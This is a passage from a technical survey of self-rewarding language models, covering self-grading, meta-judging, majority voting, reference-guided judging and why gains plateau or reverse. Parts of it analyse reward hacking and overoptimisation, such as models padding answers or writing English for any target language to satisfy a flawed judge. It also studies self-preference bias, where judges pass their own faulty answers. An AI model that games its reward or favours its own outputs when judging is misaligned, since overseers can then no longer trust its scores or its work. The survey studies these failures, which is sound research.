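The most direct method is to show the model a rubric and one of its answers and ask for a grade. This works for any prompt if the model can follow grading instructions, but answers often tie when grades are whole numbers. The model can instead read two answers and name the better one. This needs no grading scale, but five candidates make ten pairs to compare. Researchers also often run each comparison in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

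If every answer ends in a number or a choice from a list, a program can extract the final answers and select the most common one, so the model does not have to grade anything. Voting suits mathematics and logic puzzles, but not tasks such as writing a cover letter.

A model's own probabilities can also serve as scores. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask the model whether an answer is suitable and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". In one of their examples, a correct Python function for Fibonacci numbers scores 0.67, and a version that returns a wrong value for the second number scores 0.35. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, but it takes only one token per answer and rarely produces ties.

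On RewardBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored the better answer higher in 69.1% of pairs with this method, but in only 31.9% with five-point grades. The grades probably did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the model often gave both answers the same grade, which counts as a miss. Averaging several grades per answer would break many of these ties, so the gap exaggerates the difference in judgement.

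Yes-or-no scores depend heavily on the wording of the question. When Garg and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B prompts meant for other kinds of task, its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 58.4%. Some scores are also suspicious. The 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 reached 98.2% on mathematics, while the larger Llama-3-8B reached 55.0%. The smaller model may have been responding to something other than correctness, such as the solutions' formatting.

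A model already trained with DPO provides another score, the log-ratio that DPO treats as a reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes using this score to rank new answers for further rounds of training. The same model can therefore score an answer in two ways, with this ratio and with a grading prompt. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-training works better when the two scores agree.

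The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole answer, which is how *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines self-reward. It needs no grading prompt, but it favours answers the model was already likely to write. It is a poor guide for open-ended questions, where beam search, which looks for the most probable answer, did slightly worse than greedy decoding in Wu and colleagues' selection tests.

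### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced the best-known version of self-grading in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). They argued that a frozen reward model limits training because it cannot improve along with the language model. They had Llama-2-70B grade its own answers, so that each round of training would also update the judge.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written grades, so the researchers had a fine-tuned model write explanations and grades, and kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

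The judge scored each answer out of five, adding one point each for being relevant, covering much of the question, answering it usefully, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge. A fixed model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, wrote the new prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four answers and graded each one three times. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, dropped pairs with equal scores and trained the model on the rest with DPO.

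The first of the paper's three iterations is supervised fine-tuning, so only two are rounds of self-training. Judging accuracy in the table is the share of answer pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people did.

| Stage | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.94% | 1,092 | 6.78 | 78.7% |
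| After round 1 | 15.38% | 1,552 | 7.01 | 80.4% |
| After round 2 | 20.44% | 2,552 | 7.25 | 81.7% |

These win rates are not adjusted for answer length, which more than doubled, so some of the gain probably comes from length alone. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's, though people can favour long answers too.

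The gains were smaller on tasks that require correct answers. The MT-Bench score rose from 3.83 to 4.17 for mathematics, code and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 for the other categories. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of self-rewarding methods and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

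The model improved at grading as well as answering, but most of the improvement in grading came before self-training. Adding the grading examples to the fine-tuning data raised grading accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-training added another 3.0 points. The held-out set contained only 541 examples, so part of that later gain could be chance. The self-training pairs contained no grading tasks, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model graded better because it had improved at following instructions in general.

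### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) suggests that self-rewarding levels off because the method does not directly train the model as a judge. It adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two gradings of one answer and decides which follows the rubric more accurately. DPO then trains the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of answers.

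The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the grading examples from the earlier work. Each round used 5,000 prompts with seven answers per prompt, and the model graded every answer eleven times. To train the judge, they took the answer whose grades varied most for each prompt and had the meta-judge compare its gradings in pairs, in both orders. They used these comparisons to give each grading an Elo rating, as chess players are rated from their results, and the highest- and lowest-rated gradings formed a preference pair. Comparing eleven gradings this way takes up to 110 comparisons per prompt, or 550,000 per round, on top of 385,000 gradings.

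They also controlled length when choosing answers. They treated all answers scoring near the top as equal and chose the shortest. For the rejected answer, they took the longest one scoring near the bottom. If scores ran from 2 to 5 and "near" meant within 40% of that range from either end, the chosen answer would be the shortest with a score of at least 3.8, and the rejected one the longest with a score of at most 3.2.

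The table compares this method with self-rewarding under the same length control. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of harder user questions.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
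| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout, so these gains are more convincing than the raw win rates of the original experiment. Self-grading alone accounts for most of the improvement. On Arena-Hard, the final difference of 1.8 points is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, most of the final gap opened in round 4, although the researchers trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2.

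The evidence that the models became better judges is weaker than the evidence that their answers improved. On 170 pairs of answers, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time. After four rounds, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it, and each figure has a standard error of nearly four points. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven of its own answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. Agreement in round 2 was 61.6% with judge training and 54.9% without it, but by round 4 it was about 64.5% for both methods. The models' agreement with human rankings rose at first and then fell back.

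The meta-judge also developed strong biases. It chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time before training and 98% after one round. When two gradings gave the same score, the share of cases in which it chose the first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices pushed the judge's average grade from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge also began to award grades such as 4.75, although the rubric allows only whole numbers.

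When the researchers replaced the model's own judgement with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger outside reward model, the first round reached 24.6% on AlpacaEval instead of 27.9%, perhaps because Starling favours long answers.

Performance can also decline over a few rounds of self-grading. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* tested self-grading as a baseline, and a Llama-3 model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. The researchers' own method declined too. They had reused the same prompts in every round and suspect new prompts would have reduced the decline.

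### Voting on final answers

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) uses voting to build preference pairs. Suppose a model solves a problem eight times, and five solutions end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36. The method marks a solution ending in 42 as chosen and the one ending in 36 as rejected. The pair's weight in training grows with the difference in votes, here four out of eight, so clear majorities affect training more than narrow ones.

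The researchers trained Llama-3-8B models for two rounds. Without any correct answers in the training data, the second round raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.88 points when the model gave a single greedy answer. It also raised accuracy on the competition problems in MATH by up to 2.36 points. After both rounds, the models beat LMSI, an earlier method that fine-tunes on majority answers without rejected ones, by 7.20 points on GSM8K and 2.76 on MATH. Wu and colleagues found a similar advantage for DPO over fine-tuning on the best answer.

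When the researchers took a majority vote over eight answers at test time, accuracy stopped rising after the first round and sometimes fell slightly. The accuracy of single answers was catching up with that of the vote, so the second round mostly made the model more reliable at producing the answers it already gave most often.

As with MBR selection, a mistake that most solutions share wins the vote, and here the weighting makes the harm worse. If seven of eight solutions omit the conversion from minutes to hours, the only correct one becomes the rejected answer in a heavily weighted pair. Incorrect majorities are less likely on school arithmetic than on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

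### A close relative as the judge

Wu and colleagues tested something close to self-judgement in an additional experiment. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with MBR selection, using either Prometheus or Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge, and measured the results on MT-Bench.

| Stage | Prometheus as judge | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| Round 1 | 6.94 | 6.99 |
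| Round 2 | 7.45 | 7.51 |
| Round 3 | 7.55 | 7.52 |

The specialist grader and the general chat model worked equally well as judges. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-improvement with MBR is possible. But the judge was a separate model from the one in training, and it stayed fixed throughout. Although both came from the same pre-trained network, Meta had given the Instruct version used as the judge its own extensive post-training, which could have given it information about good answers that the other model lacked.

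The judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 7.54 on MT-Bench with greedy decoding in the selection tests. That score is only roughly comparable with the self-training results because it may include second-turn questions, which they leave out. Still, the trained model may have done little more than match its judge. A purer test would use the starting model, which scored 6.70, as the judge and see whether training could still raise its score above 7.5.

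### Giving the judge reference answers

Shi and colleagues still have the model judge its own outputs, but they give it an answer from a stronger model for comparison. They tested the accuracy of eleven judges on five sets of human preferences. Two came from LLMBar, which tests instruction-following with ordinary and deliberately misleading pairs of answers. The other three covered conversation, summaries written to specific instructions, and a wider range of tasks.

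References from GPT-4o raised accuracy on all five by 3.4 to 7.3 points over the researchers' own prompt without references. Weak judges benefited most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3-8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B fell by 0.9 points.

The instructions mattered as well as the references. An older prompt that supplied the same GPT-4o answers but gave little guidance on using them averaged 74.0%. The best new prompt, which told the judge to check facts against the reference and penalise unnecessary additions, averaged 79.1%. A prompt that asked only which answer was more similar to the reference averaged 77.7%, so close comparison with a good answer provides most of the benefit.

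DeepSeek-V3 wrote training references for 60,000 instructions for about 40 dollars. The researchers first fine-tuned two models on these references. Each model then wrote five answers per instruction and compared every pair, making 600,000 comparisons in all. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own best and worst answers. They ran only one round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval (AE) and scores on Arena-Hard (AH). The last five rows all start from the model fine-tuned on the references and differ in how the training pairs were selected.

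| Training | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Own judgement, no references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Own judgement, with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
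| ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

With references, each model's own judgement matched or beat ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data. But both models' largest gain on AlpacaEval came from fine-tuning on the references, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote. Llama gained 48.1 points in total: 28.9 from this fine-tuning, 13.6 from judging without references, and 5.6 from giving the judge references. Shi and colleagues therefore call the setting semi-self-improvement.

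ROUGE also produced gains here, unlike in the three-round experiment with Llama-2. The formula was similar, an average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but it compared each candidate with DeepSeek-V3's answer rather than with the model's other candidates. Selecting by ROUGE added about ten points on Arena-Hard for both models, and for Llama it came within two points of self-judging without references. This supports the view that the source of the references matters more than the formula, though the two experiments also differ in their models, prompts and training.

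The references helped most with coding and mathematics. For Qwen, they helped less with creative tasks, where a good answer can look nothing like the reference. References from the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points over self-judging without references, but raised its Arena-Hard score by 16.6 points. It is unclear why the gains on the two benchmarks differ so much.

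### Do models favour their own answers?

The main objection to self-judgement is that a model will prefer its own style and overlook its own errors. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with yes-or-no criteria. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met. Their ratio is

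$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient with all models.

The researchers first tested twelve judges on criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", eleven judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two. Some judges showed much stronger self-preference on LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, while Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 12B showed no self-preference.

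GPT-5 judged more accurately than its ratio suggests. It gave the correct verdict on 97% of the tests and rarely passed other models' faulty code, so the ratio has a small denominator. Its own mistakes might also have been harder to spot because it is a stronger programmer. But when the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may misunderstand it again while checking, which would produce this bias without any preference for style.

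HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, includes more subjective criteria. The researchers had no correct verdicts for it, so they used a majority vote of five large models. Relative to that vote, and after allowing for general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers about four extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly eleven. Two Llama 4 models, however, were stricter with their own answers than with other models' answers.

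These measurements compare one model's answers with another's, but in self-training all the candidates come from the same model. If a judge adds half a point to everything in its own style, the scores of all twelve candidates rise equally and their ranking stays the same. Errors do harm when they favour some candidates over others. For example, a model that believes bleach removes limescale will rank answers recommending bleach above those recommending vinegar. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking and make training level off sooner, but they did not test this in a training loop.

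In their results, self-preference was significantly worse when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave a grade. A judge may recognise and favour its own answer more easily when it appears beside another model's. This problem should matter less when both answers are the judge's own. Vague criteria carried more risk of bias than precise ones, and topics such as communication showed more bias than accuracy did.

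On IFEval, a majority vote of five models from different families also reduced self-preference, though some bias remained, and was at least as accurate as its members. The quality of the members mattered more than their variety. That fits the mixed results from using outside models as judges in self-training, where Prometheus did no better than a model related to the one being trained, and Starling did worse than the trained model itself. Averaging many grades from a single model, as *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does, cannot correct the model's consistent mistakes.

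### Filtering by consistency

Another response is to train only on answers that the model can reproduce. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) does this without human-written questions. Given only a topic such as "college mathematics", the model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer, which then go through two filters.

In the first filter, the model solves the question again without seeing its earlier solution, and then solves a paraphrased version. The filter drops the question if either answer differs from the original one. The second filter drops questions that the model already answers the same way every time, because it would learn little from them. The remaining questions have a stable answer that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

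The training step uses a second copy of the model, the teacher, instead of preference pairs. The teacher receives the question and the worked solution, while the student receives only the question. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which stops one bad batch from changing the targets abruptly.

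The method raised the MMLU score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, from 37.5 to 47.7 when the model answered without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the model scored 69.9 before training and gained only 1.2 points. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer immediately questions it could already solve by reasoning. The result on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, because accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.9% with reasoning allowed.

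The filters account for about half of the ten-point gain on MMLU. Without them the score reached 42.7. The first filter raised it to 45.4, and the second to 47.7. The training method is also less sensitive to wrong answers in the data than ordinary fine-tuning. When Sick and colleagues turned off the filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, their method lost 1.9 points and fine-tuning lost 5.7. The teacher uses the supplied answer as a hint and can still give weight to a different step that it rates as more plausible.

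The gains did not continue indefinitely:

| Rounds of training | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 37.5 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 |

Each round used 285 questions, so the model reached its peak after about 2,000. Repeated runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, which makes the later fall of 1.5 points suggestive but not conclusive. Performance did not collapse within the 20 rounds tested. But the filters check the model's outputs for consistency, not correctness, so consistent errors still enter the training data, as Sick and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose the seven-round setting by comparing MMLU scores, which require an answer key, and they leave to later work the problem of deciding when to stop without one.

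## Why gains level off or reverse

Most of the runs described so far improved for two or three rounds and then slowed, and a few got worse. Four mechanisms can cause this, and several can act on the same run. The scores may stop telling the candidates apart. The model may pick up habits that raise its score without improving its answers, which is overoptimisation. If the score comes from the model itself, training may only concentrate probability on answers the model already favoured, which is sharpening. Finally, the training step can have side effects, such as longer answers, under any metric. The mechanisms show up in different ways:

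| Mechanism | Score on the metric | Quality on an outside test | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking signal | Flattens | Flattens | Chosen and rejected answers score alike, and ties increase |
| Overoptimisation | Keeps rising | Flattens, then falls | One habit, such as padding, spreads across prompts |
| Sharpening | Rises towards its maximum | Rises, then settles or falls | Repeated answers to one prompt become nearly identical |
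| Training side effects | May fall too | Falls | Length, variety or the share of valid answers shifts |

### When the scores stop separating candidates

A simple model shows how much one round of selection can add. Suppose the candidates for a prompt differ in true quality with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, quality and metric score both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. On average, the highest-scoring of $N$ candidates is better than a typical candidate by

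$$\rho \, \sigma \, m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. For twelve candidates, $m_N$ is 1.63.

Among the judges Wu and colleagues measured, the highest correlation with GPT-4o's grades was 0.144. With 12 candidates, that correlation gives a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.5 would give 0.81. Raising the number of candidates to 30 would lift the weaker judge's gain only to 0.29, so a better metric helps far more than extra sampling.

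Training makes the candidates more alike, which lowers $\sigma$. If the spread halves and the correlation stays the same, the gain halves. But the correlation probably falls as well, because small differences in quality are harder to detect. Suppose the score equals true quality plus an error whose standard deviation $\tau$ does not change. Then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

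and halving $\sigma$ lowers a correlation of 0.144 to 0.073. The gain drops from 0.23 to 0.06 of the original standard deviation, about a quarter of what it was.

Jiang and colleagues found that the spread of meanings in Qwen-7B's answers had fallen by 11% to 21% after one round of semantic voting. The spread of quality need not have changed by the same amount. If it fell by 15% each round, the third round would gain 72% as much as the first with a constant correlation between the metric and quality, and about half as much with a constant amount of error in the metric.

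In this model, the gain approaches zero but never becomes negative while $\rho$ is positive. A shrinking signal can therefore explain why gains level off, but not why a language model gets worse.

Tied scores weaken the signal further. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that graded translations either one at a time or by comparing them in groups of two to four. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the maximum score to 28–64% of translations, depending on the test set, when it graded them one at a time, and to 22–40% when it compared them in groups. For DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 19–47% to 3–13%.

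If 64% of candidates share the top grade, the grade cannot distinguish among them. A random pick from that group lies 0.58 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's underlying scale, compared with 1.63 for the best of twelve, so almost two-thirds of the gain is lost. Best–worst pairs still carry some information because the rejected answer can come from the bottom of the ranking. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the top grade. With groups of four and independent grades, this would happen in about one group in six.

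Comparing the group also raised the average accuracy of Gemini's rankings from 56.2% to 70.1%. Part of that increase comes from how Yang and colleagues count ties, because they mark a tied pair wrong unless the reference ranking also ties it. But ties hurt training in much the same way as they lower this measure.

Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from each kind of judge. Rewards from the judge that graded each translation alone neared their maximum early in training, while rewards from the judge that compared translations rose more slowly and kept varying. Averaging over many pseudo-references, as MBR does, breaks most ties, but it can't recover differences that a judge doesn't detect in any comparison.

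### Overoptimisation

If a score is the sum of quality and error, a high score can also mislead. On average, a share $\rho^2$ of the winner's lead in score reflects real quality, and the rest is error in the winner's favour. This share is 25% when $\rho$, the correlation between score and quality, is 0.5, and 2% when it is 0.144.

A judge's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of preference pairs, but its recurring errors do not. If the judge gives slightly higher grades to long or confident answers, the pairs will favour length and confidence on every kind of prompt, and the model can learn these traits as easily as it learns accuracy. Early on, real faults in the model's answers may be common enough to dominate the pairs. Once the model has corrected most of them, the judge's recurring errors make up more of what remains to be learned.

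*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a standard way to measure overoptimization. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges and labels training data for a smaller proxy reward model. The language model trains on the proxy's scores, while researchers track how both reward models score its outputs. The gold model only approximates human judgment, but its score is the true objective within the experiment, so researchers can measure that objective directly, which is not possible in ordinary training.

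In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the reward model prevents overoptimisation. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model for four rounds. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from the labels. The language model then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

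In one study, researchers measured how far training had moved the model by the KL divergence, calculated as the log-ratio from the DPO loss averaged over the trained model's own answers. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original each time kept positive gold scores even beyond that divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

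Retraining helps because the proxy is trained on the kind of answers the model now writes. A proxy trained only on the first model's answers must score text unlike anything in its training data. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or averaging several reward models. Proxies with 160 million parameters also did better than smaller ones.

Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights worked better than continuing, but the most overoptimised runs still did not recover.

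Wu and colleagues never retrained Prometheus and started each round from the previous model, both riskier choices. But Prometheus has 100 times as many parameters as the smaller proxy, and Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wolf and colleagues' experiment therefore gives little evidence of how soon a run with Prometheus would go wrong. Retraining the proxy also requires new labels from a more reliable source, and self-training is meant to avoid the need for such labels.

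A fixed metric can fail badly. When Yang and colleagues used the judge that graded each translation on its own as the reward, a separate judge's score for translation from Chinese into English rose from 85.5 to 89.0. Its score for translation from English into seven European languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2, because the model tended to write English whatever language the prompt asked for. When the judge that compared translations supplied the reward, the same score rose to 83.9. The first judge had therefore failed to penalise an obvious error, which then spread, in addition to running out of higher grades to give.

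### Sharpening

Even a plateau can have a different cause when the reward comes from the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses such rewards on problems with checkable answers. It excludes general self-rewarding methods, so its results apply directly to majority voting on maths problems but only by analogy to a model that grades its own essays.

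Suppose a model gives its most common answer with probability $p$, and training rewards that answer with 1 and every other answer with 0. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the best policy for this objective gives the answer a new probability of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with probability 0.60 rises to 0.80, then to 0.92 and 0.97. Each round multiplies its odds by about 2.7, whether or not the answer is correct. These values are upper limits, because a real update goes only part of the way.

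Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model has two possible answers to each of 100 problems, one of them right, and gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the more common answer is right on 70 problems, a single random answer is right 54% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives the more common answer, so accuracy rises to 70%. A majority vote over many samples would have reached the same accuracy without training. If the more common answer is right on only 30 problems, sharpening lowers accuracy from 46% to 30%.

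This explains why single answers in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* became as accurate as the majority vote while the vote stopped improving. It also suggests stopping once a model's single answers agree with its majority vote, because training on that vote then brings no further gain.

In experiments, performance often fell after reaching that point. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding agreement with the majority of its own answers. At first the model matched or beat one trained with the correct answers on three competition tests. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards derived from the model and varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples. Performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps,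 or four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the product, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with majority voting. The first two failures are as much overoptimisation as sharpening, because the model could score as more certain just by shortening or repeating its output.

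He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the uncertainty rewards. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model had started with, right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training that made the model more certain of a mistake could still help it on other problems. After training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two problems it had not trained on and had previously got wrong.

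### How training on many problems can cause collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that a model might end up giving the same answer to every problem because the problems share parameters. The formula for a single problem cannot explain this outcome. Some changes to a model, such as a preference for a certain number or format, affect its answers to every problem. A shared parameter receives training signal from all the problems, while parameters specific to one problem receive only that problem's share.

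Ding's basic model has $N$ problems with two possible answers each. For a majority vote among three samples, the average push towards the answer with probability $p$ is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero when the model is evenly split or completely certain, and reaches its maximum, $F^\star = 0.096$, at a probability of about 0.79. A small shift shared by all the problems grows below that probability and shrinks above it. With more problems, the model takes longer to become certain about each one, so the shared shift has more time to grow.

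In Ding's simulations, the model collapsed once

$$\lambda^2 N \ln\!\left(\frac{F^\star}{F}\right)$$

passed about 2.6, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence and $F$ is the push at the start. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the model starts at 60% certainty on each problem, the limit is about 370 problems. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers it to about 90, and starting at 75% certainty raises it to about 10,000. The value of $\lambda$ here is invented, and measuring it in a large language model would be difficult.

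He et al. found that training was stable with up to 128 problems, but reward hacking appeared consistently with 512 or more. The theory matches this result, which sharpening alone does not predict. Ding also tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the model collapse again.

That is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory does not yet reliably predict collapse. Predictions based on the starting network could rank runs by risk, but they were right about whether a run would collapse no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse. Training on several problems can also reduce the risk, because becoming more certain on one can carry over to the next. Reusing the same few prompts in self-training would be a poor response to this risk in any case, since a narrow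 set leaves out skills the model needs.

Responses to open-ended tasks can converge on shared habits, even though no single answer fits every prompt. The spread of "Certainly!" in Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments looks like an example, although they did not test this explanation.

### What the guarantees for self-rewarding cover

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems at first to contradict these failures, since the paper proves that repeated self-rewarding succeeds under certain assumptions. Success there means that the model becomes confident in its own most likely answer. After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the chance that this answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

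$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model ever gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top two answers. The quantity $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the top answer's probability in the starting model, so it is large when that model is unsure.

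The proof assumes that the reward is the answer's own log-probability, that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, and that the type of model used can represent the ideal result of each update. It has no term for correctness, so a model that grows more certain of a false claim, such as that bleach removes limescale, would satisfy the guarantee. The theorem describes sharpening but does not rule out the harm sharpening can do.

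Any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound, because $B_T$ is never larger than $A$. This is because $c$ is a minimum that includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. Using four times as many samples per round would also halve the bound. The paper nevertheless emphasises $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with each round, and concludes that repetition overcomes a poor start.

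The bound is also very loose for long answers. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. With $c$ that small, $n$ would have to exceed a billion for the bound to be informative. The theory is more relevant to short answers, such as the final number in a maths problem.

### Side effects of the training step

The training method can also make a model worse, even if the metric ranks its answers well. For example, answers grew longer in every round of the MBR self-training with DPO described earlier, and DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers as long as it lowers the probability of rejected answers more.

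Gains can also level off or reverse because the model's outputs lose variety. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, where they trained a model to list which of its own layers should be updated when it learns from a new text. In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on only the best list soon led the model to repeat a few lists. A preference loss called IPO preserved more variety.

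IPO minimises

$$\left(\text{gap} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where the gap is the difference between the two log-ratios that DPO also uses. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, and once a pair reaches it, the loss no longer pushes the answers apart. DPO has no such target. At a gap of 5 it still pushes about three-quarters as hard as it did at the start. The lists that Wang and colleagues trained on are short and highly structured, so essays or advice may behave differently.

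Variety can grow before it falls. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* measured how widely a model's probability spreads over possible continuations. In repeated rounds of DPO, the spread at first grew along with a personality trait, and it dropped only in runs where the text became much less coherent. Average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle in the paper's examples, so a judge's coherence score may miss damage that a simple measure like sentence length reveals.

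### Curves from proof rewriting and spreadsheet formulas

Tasks with exact scores help separate these causes, because a program can check every answer. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can verify. It trained separately for shorter proofs, proofs divided into more independent parts, and proofs that name fewer outside results. Each round reused candidates from the previous one to prevent collapse.

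In *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters learned to write spreadsheet formulas from plain-language requests. The table shows the average improvement for proofs, taking the best of 16 attempts, and the percentage of formulas that exactly match the reference.

| Task | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, shorter | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
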